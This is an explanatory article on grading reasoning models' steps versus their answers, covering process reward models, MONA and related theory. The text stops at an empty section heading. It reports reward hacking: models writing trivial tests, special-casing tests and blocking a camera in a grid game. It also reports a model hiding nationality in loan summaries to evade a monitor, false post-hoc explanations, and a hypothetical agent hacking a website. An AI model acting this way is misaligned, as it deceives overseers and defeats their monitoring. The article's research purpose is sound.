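# Supervising Reasoning Models on Every Step or Only on Answers and Explanations

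## Answers, steps and explanations as targets of supervision

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, usually called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. On a hard problem, the chain of thought can run to thousands of words, including false starts. Developers train these models by scoring what they write, and they can score different parts of the text. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. A developer can also score the answer together with an explanation that the model writes for a reader. The choice affects how often the answers are right. It may also affect whether the working is sound and whether a reader can learn from it how the model reached its answer.

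### How a reasoning model learns

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language-model training, Lambert (2026) compares two models' replies to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. An ordinary chat model began with the poem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote several paragraphs about imagery, themes and rhyme before the poem. Such preliminary writing is useful for a sum or a proof because every later step can use the partial results already written. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation. Writing down intermediate results lets the number of steps grow with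 the difficulty of the problem.

Trainers can teach a model by imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning. They collect worked examples and adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in those examples more probable. If the examples contain full solutions, the model learns the steps along with the answers, but a person or another model has to write those solutions first.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way of scoring attempts. The model, called the policy in this setting, produces attempts, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. For reasoning models, Lambert summarizes this as a loop that samples several answers to each question, shifts the parameters towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. The score can come from comparing a number with an answer key in mathematics, or from running tests in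 programming.

### One fraction, graded three ways

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the two kinds of feedback as formulas. Let $x$ be the question, $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ the steps and $y$ the final answer. The reward on the answer alone is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

which equals 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The steps do not appear in it at all. The reward on the process is a sum over steps,

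$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the grade for step $t$ in the light of the question and everything up to that point.

Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 and writes three steps: the fraction is 16/64; cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below; that leaves 1/4. The answer is right, so $R_{\text{out}} = 1$, but cancelling digits is not a valid operation and works here by luck. Apart from trivial cases and reciprocals, the only other two-digit fractions for which it works are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Cancelling the 6s in 36/64 gives 3/4, when the correct value is 9/16.

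A person grading the steps would accept the statement of the problem and reject the cancelling. Under a common convention, everything after the first serious mistake also counts as wrong, so the solution earns 1 point out of 3.

Someone then asks the model how it got its answer, and it writes, "Divide both by 16." This is a post-hoc explanation (or post-hoc rationale), an account of the reasons for an answer that the model gives after producing the answer. The arithmetic is correct, since 16 divided by 16 is 1 and 64 divided by 16 is 4, so a grader who sees only the answer and the explanation will pass both. But the model did not do this division to get its answer. The grader can check that the explanation supports the answer, but cannot tell from it whether the model did what it describes.

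Models can reach a correct answer through wrong steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues define the trace error rate as the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They exclude solutions with wrong answers because an answer key is enough to filter those out, but it doesn't catch wrong steps that lead to a correct answer.

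### Credit assignment and reward hacking

When one number covers a whole attempt, the training procedure has to spread it over hundreds or thousands of tokens with no indication of which ones earned it. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it is visible in the simplest update rule for reinforcement learning, which Bista sets out and which shortens to

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_n).$$

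Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the model's parameters, $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the expected reward on that question. Each $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$, the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. The factor $R - b$ is the same for every token. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a variant that samples 16 attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a correct attempt contains "cancel the sixes", those words get the same +1.73 as the rest of the attempt.

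The cancelling habit fails far more often than it succeeds, so an answer check will eventually train it away, provided the training questions include enough fractions like 36/64. Answer checks are less useful on hard problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed provides little information. Grading each step shows where the error occurred.

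Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers of the score did not want. Lambert illustrates automatic grading with a request for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, which three tests check at positions 0, 1 and 10. A program that just stored those three values would pass. Grading steps can also lead to reward hacking. Bista warns that if a grader favours steps that look plausible, the policy may come to sound correct while growing less reliable. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, only for correct answers and correct formatting. It did not use learned reward models to judge either outcomes or steps because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, they are prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

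### Models that do the grading

A learned grader is still useful where no answer key exists, or where someone wants to choose the best of many attempts. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. The training formulas in Lambert differ in little except the label. For an ORM the loss on one solution of $T$ tokens is

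$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r \log p_t + (1-r)\log(1-p_t)\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of a correct outcome at token $t$, and $r$ is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A single $r$ serves for every token. For a PRM with $K$ steps it is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big),$$

where $q_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is correct and $y_i$ is that step's own label.

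The word "outcome" refers to where the labels come from. An ORM takes the whole solution as input, so it can learn patterns in the steps even though nobody labelled them. In the fraction example, its training target is 1 throughout, for the invalid step "cancel the sixes" as well as for the answer "1/4". Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own ORM, whose automatic labels mark a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

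To rank whole solutions with a PRM, they multiply the step probabilities together, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of the cancelling solution 0.99, 0.03 and 0.90. The product is about 0.03. A solution that divides by 16 and scores 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 comes out at about 0.94. One bad step sinks the total, as it should in mathematics. (In the first comparisons the two kinds of grader performed about equally on easy problems, and the PRM did better on harder ones.)

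A person can label each step by judging whether it is correct. A cheaper method uses rollouts, which are completions that the trainer samples from a given point to measure how often they end in the right answer. The two methods can disagree. Nearly every rollout that starts just after "cancel the sixes" will end in 1/4, so the cheaper method would mark that step as good, even though a person would mark it as wrong. Lambert still counts a model trained on rollout labels as a PRM because it learns from a label for each step, although those labels are based on outcomes.

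The literature uses these terms even more loosely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls any model that scores a complete response an outcome reward model (ORM), even if the score represents human preference. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses "process supervision" for a single grade on the entire reasoning trace, reasoning that individual steps are difficult to grade when a request has no single right answer.

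### Chain of thought, presented solution, post-hoc explanation

In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the model wrote its working and its solution as a single text, so grading one meant grading the other. Uesato and colleagues define the answer to a word problem as the full reasoning trace, with the number on the last line. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, describes the method as training a model to "produce a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans".

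A model's reasoning, solution and explanation have since become separate outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that users of the o1 models see the answer and a model-written summary of the chain of thought, but not the raw chain of thought. DeepSeek's template puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A current model may therefore produce a chain of thought while it works, then a presented solution (the worked answer or proof it gives the user), and later, if someone asks, a post-hoc explanation.

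In its chain of thought, a model simplifying 16/64 might cancel the sixes to get 1/4, then check that both fractions equal 0.25. Its presented solution might be "Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4," and its explanation, when requested, might be "I divided both by 16." The presented solution is a true statement about the fractions, but the explanation is a false account of what the model did, because it cancelled the sixes.

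Chains of thought also look different from solutions. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that chains of thought branch, double back and are loosely connected, while final responses are linear and polished. Existing PRMs had learned mostly from polished responses. The researchers had a large PRM score outputs from two reasoning models on 1,000 problems. Its scores separated the two models fairly clearly on the final responses but much less clearly on the chains of thought. The researchers then had PRMs select 1,000 of 59,000 examples to train a smaller model. The smaller model solved 33.3% of a 2024 mathematics competition when the large PRM selected examples by their chains of thought, and 36.7% when it selected them by their final responses. That gap is one question in thirty, so the score distributions are better evidence that a grader fit for solutions may be unfit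 for chains of thought.

"Supervising the steps" can now mean grading the steps of the presented solution or grading the chain of thought. Developers have made different choices about which parts to grade. For general requests, DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on R1's final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on both the reasoning and the summary. OpenAI wrote that it could not train user preferences or policy compliance onto o1's chain of thought if the text was to remain useful for monitoring. This does not flatly contradict what the company said in 2023, when graders judged mathematical correctness in text that was also the solution. The 2023 models had no private chain of thought, so their results are not direct evidence about grading one.

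### Correct answers, sound steps, faithful reasoning

These choices serve three aims: correct answers, sound steps and faithful reasoning. Steps are sound when each follows from the problem and the steps before it. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer. Success at one aim is not evidence of success at another.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give correct answers with invalid steps. They trained small models, of 124 million parameters, on synthetic word problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. Every training example had valid steps. On problems no longer than those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid steps, and vice versa. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct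 answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these invalid solutions passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. Sometimes the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, an error a casual reader would miss. In another run, the researchers shuffled 10% of the text in the training solutions. The resulting model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean data, but none of its written solutions passed the check.

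These are tiny models that learned by imitation, and the percentages need not carry over to large reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues are also explicit that they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid solution on the page leaves open what computation took place inside the network, and so does a valid one. The fraction shows why the distinction matters:

| How the model reached 1/4 | What it wrote | Correct answer | Sound steps | Faithful |
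|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the sixes | "Cancel the sixes" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cancelled the sixes | "Divide both by 16" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Divided by 16 | "Divide both by 16" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An honest report of a bad method is useful because it lets a reader catch the fault. Safety researchers care about this and use the term monitorability for how well an observer can tell from a model's outputs and reasoning whether it is misbehaving. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by writing "cancel the sixes", and a trainer penalises that step. The model may learn to divide, as the trainer intended, or it may keep cancelling and learn to write "divide both by 16". The text and the reward are the same in both cases, so the trainer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the model's answer for 36/64, where cancelling the sixes gives the wrong result.

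## The arguments for supervising steps and the objections to them

The main argument for supervising steps is that some tasks have no answer key. The results of some take decades to appear, and others can be judged only by a measure that a capable system could manipulate. Two researchers at Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, made this argument in 2022. Later writers narrowed it, criticised it and based a training method on it.

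### Missing outcomes and gamed outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, apply the distinction to whole systems as well as to training signals. Developers of a process-based system divide a task into parts that people understand and supervise directly. Developers of an outcome-based system tune everything together to improve the final result. To build software that advises a business, for example, developers could train it on returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or on the judgement of a well-informed supervisor who assesses each proposal before anyone knows the result.

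Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that supervising steps could make models more capable at tasks that yield outcome data slowly or not at all, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a vaccine or choosing a policy. People already trust some conclusions that they cannot check against past results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them. If developers can split a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, people can demonstrate and grade those without waiting for the outcome. To advise someone on iron supplements, for instance, a system could search for studies, discard those that are not randomised trials or whose participants differ too much from the person asking, and summarise the rest. A literature review divides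 easily into such steps. It is much less clear whether research or government does, and Stuhlmüller and Byun call splitting tasks up the fundamental problem to solve.

The second argument is about safety. Nobody can write down an objective such as "avoid every side effect we would dislike if we understood it", so developers train on a proxy. No proxy fully distinguishes what is good from what only seems good. As systems improve, training produces easier ways to raise the proxy, and eventually the easiest may be to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution. If people judge each part of a system by whether it does its own job, the system has no overall measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", which is too strong, because a person's judgement of a part is also a measure, and a system can learn to satisfy it without doing the job well.

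They conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. They hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts. One commenter on the essay asked why a system's maintainers would build in such a rule when they would be under pressure to improve the metric. Another doubted that these systems stay easy to understand as they grow, arguing that thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a learned system with a known objective, so people might do better to spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome. Developers have since trained on outcomes where answers are easy to check, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

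This history fits a rule of thumb from Uesato and colleagues that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. For computer chip layouts, power consumption and area are good measures, while grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. For question answering, a correct answer is an incomplete measure, because users can hardly rely on it without seeing the sources. User satisfaction is an unreliable measure, because an assistant rewarded for total satisfaction over many conversations could shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An action gets no reward for causing such a shift if users rate each action separately and training credits each action only with its own rating.

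Uesato and colleagues also expect feedback on steps and feedback on answers to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound steps. But a model rewarded for user satisfaction can raise its score by manipulating the user. Experiments on mathematics problems may therefore understate how much the choice of feedback matters on other tasks.

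### Supervising actions or reasoning text

In a word problem, the model's only actions are the reasoning steps it writes, but an agent that books restaurant tables also acts on the world. It might write "the booking form is probably under Contact", click the link, and eventually get a table or fail to. A grader could score the sentence, the click or the booking. Scoring the click on its own merits removes the reward for schemes whose benefit comes several clicks later. Scoring the sentence helps with this only if the sentence faithfully reflects the model's reasoning, and Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal activations.

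Holden Karnofsky's version, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), supervises plans and actions. He suggests asking a system for a plan and rewarding it for how good the plan looks to people, regardless of how the plan works out. The system could still earn reward by misleading the person who reads the plan, but it would gain nothing by tampering with anything else in the world.

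In comments to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, Karnofsky applies the proposal to agents that carry out their own steps. The agent thinks for a limited time, takes a step, and repeats. Most steps go ahead with no effect on training. At random moments, an overseer has the agent generate several alternative next steps, probes its reasons, and picks the one that seems best without knowing how any would turn out. Training then favours that choice. Karnofsky claims only that this avoids singling out dangerous behaviour for reward just because it happened to work.

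Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, writes that he at first thought the main benefit of process-based supervision was that people could read what the system was doing. That would be weak protection, because hidden computation produces each readable step, and the steps could conceal a different plan. But Karnofsky's version lets the agent brainstorm for five hours in a way that nobody can follow, provided it cannot affect the world during that time. Byrnes attributes the safety benefit to confining the agent while it thinks, which safety researchers call boxing, and to myopic training, in which each update applies only to what the agent did since its previous step. He agrees that the two together solve one particular problem, in which a little unnoticed power-seeking earns reward and grows into more.

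Karnofsky denied that boxing, or confining the agent, was essential. In reply, Byrnes described an agent with open internet access that has to design a cheaper lidar unit, a laser sensor for cars. It hacks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose an excellent first step. The overseer sees only the proposal and rewards it. Karnofsky replied that developers could restrict the agent's tools while it generates alternatives for an audit and leave it unrestricted otherwise. This would work, but it confines the agent at the moments that training reinforces, so Karnofsky conceded most of Byrnes's point.

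Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more deeply about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits the rewards in training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. An overseer's approval depends partly on expected consequences, so an agent that cares about the future may do well in audits, and training would then make it care about the future more. Byrnes considers this a massive unsolved problem. Karnofsky thinks it is noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding bad behaviour. Byrnes was assuming that future systems would depend on reinforcement learning far more than the language models of 2023 did.

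### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a precise training rule at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their starting point is a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning with step grades. If the grades are $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, ordinary training credits the action at step $i$ with

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T,$$

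where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. An early action therefore earns credit for every later grade that it makes possible, even though someone graded each step. MONA credits the action only with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A_i$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

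In training, the agent proposes an action, and the overseer scores it by predicting how valuable it will be in the current situation. The overseer may first hear the agent's explanation or do research. Training makes actions with high scores more likely. The agent then takes the action, which creates a new situation, and the next action gets its own score. Later events don't change the earlier action's score. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that prepare for later ones, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

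Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is scored on those tests. Easy tests and demanding tests both score 0.9 for correctness. The program scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the demanding ones. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the demanding tests with 1.5, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the easy ones. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, the demanding tests receive more credit, and the agent learns to write those.

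Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-test strategy a multi-step reward hack, because it takes at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, though it does have an incentive to influence the approval for that action. The proof covers the incentives that training creates and does not guarantee behaviour, since every step of a harmful plan might happen to look good, or a model might have acquired long-term goals in some other way.

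"Process supervision" can therefore refer to either of two separate choices, whether to grade steps and whether to pass rewards back to earlier steps. In a discussion under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), also titled *MONA*, Shah explains that a developer can grade steps and still pass rewards back. The main experiments changed only whether rewards were passed back.

### Experiments and costs

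Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with the same rewards under both methods. In one, the model had to write tests and then a program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had never seen. The MONA model had a lower training score but wrote better programs.

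In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given the same finances, it wrote that a Welsh applicant had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

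The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

A third experiment used a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. The agent can score twice by pushing one block in front of the camera. With accurate forecasts, an agent trained one step at a time played as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but at some horizons it still played well without blocking the camera.

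The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a second, frozen model finish the loan task, the first model again learned to slip nationality into its summaries. The same objection applies to step grades based on rollouts.

MONA also has the drawback of giving up measured reward, almost by definition, because it does not maximise the total. It would probably never have found Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players and later proved brilliant. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve their monitoring instead. They designed MONA for much more capable systems whose results people cannot reliably evaluate. Their evidence comes from small environments that they built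 to invite reward hacking. In a further environment, a series of auctions, ordinary training did not settle into the expected collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive.

Producing good forecasts may be the hard part. In the grid experiment, the researchers could compute them from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned overseers instead. In Heath's best calibrated run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These small pilot runs suggest that a weak overseer can prevent reward hacking mainly by leaving the agent unable to do the task.

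### What overseers can and cannot judge

Byrnes expects supervising steps to be a far greater disadvantage on long projects. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor who has not followed the project cannot tell whether the answer matters. The auditor has to do more than find the question reasonable, because training gives the agent no preference among proposals that score equally well, and the useful one may be among a million similar ones. Requests for information are also hard to judge because the auditor cannot see whether the agent really is unsure, for example when it proposes to buy a $225 laser-safety standard to check a rule. Byrnes allowed that supervising steps might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage, for the systems of 2023, and worried that there might be good answers to these objections.

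One answer is to give the overseer more information. Shah recommends showing the overseer the history of the task and the immediate result of each action. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on "Menu" when the task is to book a table, they can then see the mistake and approve going back, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table. Farquhar and colleagues would also limit each step to the largest unit that overseers can evaluate accurately, and Uesato and colleagues suggest using AI assistance, such as debates between models, to help people understand more. These measures should be enough for errands. They help less with the aeroplane, because an overseer who has to understand months of design work is close to redoing the project.

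It might seem that a model trained on approval can never surpass its teacher. But judging is often easier than producing, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward an expert $\pi$ would expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. If the overseer's approval equals the expected value of $v_\pi$ in the next situation $s'$, the MONA agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

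$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s')\big].$$

The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the best option scores at least as high. Choosing the highest-scoring option in every situation therefore earns at least as much reward as the expert would. A chess player may likewise fail to find a strong move but recognise, once someone else plays it, that the position is winning. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and accurate forecasts, and it covers only measured reward. In both language-model experiments, performance on the true objective rose during MONA training, although the researchers had prompted the coding model to start out as a bad programmer.

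Step supervision is then limited by how well the teacher can recognise good steps, and people may misjudge them. Byrnes cites expert Go players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's. An overseer who approves only familiar steps would have trained those moves away. An overseer may also accept a wrong step because it looks familiar. For example, a hurried grader might accept "cancel the sixes" in 16/64 because it looks like cancelling a common factor, a standard way to simplify a fraction.

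Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to approve a step. An overseer can ask whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, which is very safe but rules out plans beyond the overseer's own ability. Or the overseer can estimate the step's value assuming the agent will continue. Their main experiments used the second method, which allows unfamiliar steps that the agent can explain. Those experiments do not show how often people mistake familiarity for soundness, because models and programs did the grading.

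Asking the agent for an explanation gives it another way to game the grader. Byrnes predicts that explanations would become more elaborate, then manipulative, and would end in disinformation wherever auditors could not check them. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In some runs the coding model wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected output for each test, until a penalty on long programs removed the incentive. Karnofsky, Byrnes, and Farquhar and colleagues all reply that fooling a grader about one step is much less dangerous than a scheme that runs across many. That is plausible for takeovers and tampering, where the harm depends on a long plan. The reply is less helpful to someone who needs a sound proof, because a single persuasive false step can invalidate it.

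## What mathematical results say about learning from steps and from answers

A common argument for grading steps is that step labels carry more information than answer labels. For example, suppose a solution has ten steps, each step is right with probability 0.9 regardless of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is. The whole solution is right with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

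The usual measure of the information in a label is its entropy, in bits. A label that takes one of two values with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ carries

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which comes to about 0.93 for the right-or-wrong label on the answer. Now suppose a grader reports the position of the first error, or that there is none. The grader checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one. Each check yields $h(0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits, and the expected number of checks is $1 + 0.9 + \cdots + 0.9^9 \approx 6.51$. The label therefore carries $0.469 \times 6.51 \approx 3.05$ bits, a little over three times as much as the answer label.

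The ratio depends on how good the model already is. If each step is right only half the time, one solution in 1,024 is entirely right. The answer label is then almost always "wrong", so it carries about 0.011 bits, while the position of the first error still carries 2.00 bits.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

For the better of these two models, three times the information is a modest advantage, because comparing an answer with a key takes almost no effort and a developer can easily collect three times as many answer labels. A learner can also combine these labels, much as a shopper can work out the price of each item from the totals on many receipts, provided that the baskets differ enough.

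Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. Their learner has a fixed log of attempts by an old policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Each attempt has $H$ steps, and at each step the policy is in some state $s$ and takes some action $a$, which earns a reward $r^\star(s,a)$. Under process supervision the log shows every reward, and under outcome supervision it shows only their total, $R$. The learner with totals looks for step rewards that add up correctly, by least squares:

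$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \big(r(\tau) - R\big)^2,$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the candidate rewards along attempt $\tau$. It then writes the fitted rewards into a second part of the log and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

The fitted rewards are trustworthy only for situations that the log covers. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)},$$

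where $P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)$ is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and $P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)$ is the same probability for the old policy. A small $C_{\text{sa}}$ means that the new policy does nothing that was very rare in the log. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the new policy's estimated total reward is then at most a constant times

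$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. If the number of steps doubles, the bound calls for eight times as many attempts. In this sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

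Coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between A and B, and both choices always lead to the same next state. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always chooses A. The new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$, but it produces the sequence of ten As 1,024 times as often. It is surprising that the larger number doesn't govern the error, since the labels describe whole attempts.

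The change-of-measure lemma rules this out. Let $f$ be the true reward minus the fitted reward at each step. Least squares makes the sum of $f$ small along logged attempts, but an error of +0.3 at one step might be hiding an error of −0.3 at another, and a new policy might run into only one of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the lemma bounds the damage:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

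The proof considers a state that the old policy often reaches, by various routes. What happens after that state does not depend on the route. If the errors accumulated before it varied widely between routes, the later errors could not cancel them all, and the logged totals would be noticeably wrong. So the error accumulated before a frequently visited state must be nearly the same on every route, and so must the error accumulated after it. States that break this rule are rare in the log, and the new policy reaches them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old policy does. An attempt that avoids them has a small total error.

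This argument requires different routes to reach the same state. A language model's state is usually the entire text so far, so routes that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures of coverage then essentially coincide, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ would be 1,024 in the ten-choice example. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is useful only if some coarser description of the state works, such as one that treats two wordings of the same partial result as the same state.

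The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, which an answer key does not provide. For the solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64, the step grades add up to 1 out of 3, while the answer key gives full marks. The theorem applies to a learner that receives only the total of 1 out of 3. It also applies if the only reward is for a correct final answer, but then the step rewards are zero until the end, so recording them adds no information beyond the outcome. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. That inference is fair where both kinds of feedback measure the same thing, but it does not follow where a grader of steps would fail a solution that the answer key passes.

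### Advantages as step rewards

Developers often estimate step rewards from the rollouts of some policy $\mu$. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the total reward that $\mu$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ the total it can expect after first taking action $a$. The advantage of the action is the difference,

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the true reward, whichever $\mu$ supplied them. This follows from an older identity,

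$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, both sides are largest for the same $\pi$. They also prove that using $Q^\mu$ itself as the step reward can fail, with a loss of at least a third of the maximum reward in one constructed problem.

A small example shows why. Suppose trial and error solves a problem 60% of the time, whoever tries it. A clever substitution always solves it if the second step is right, but $\mu$ always gets that step wrong. With $Q^\mu$ as the reward for each of the two steps, trial and error earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and a correct substitution earns 0 + 1 = 1. Training would favour the worse method because it collects credit for the same prospect twice. If $\mu$ itself starts with trial and error, the advantages are 0 + 0 for trial and error and −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 for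 the substitution, which is exactly the gain in the success rate. (MONA does not add up scores across steps, but with $\mu$ as its overseer it would also choose trial and error here.)

### When every step has to succeed

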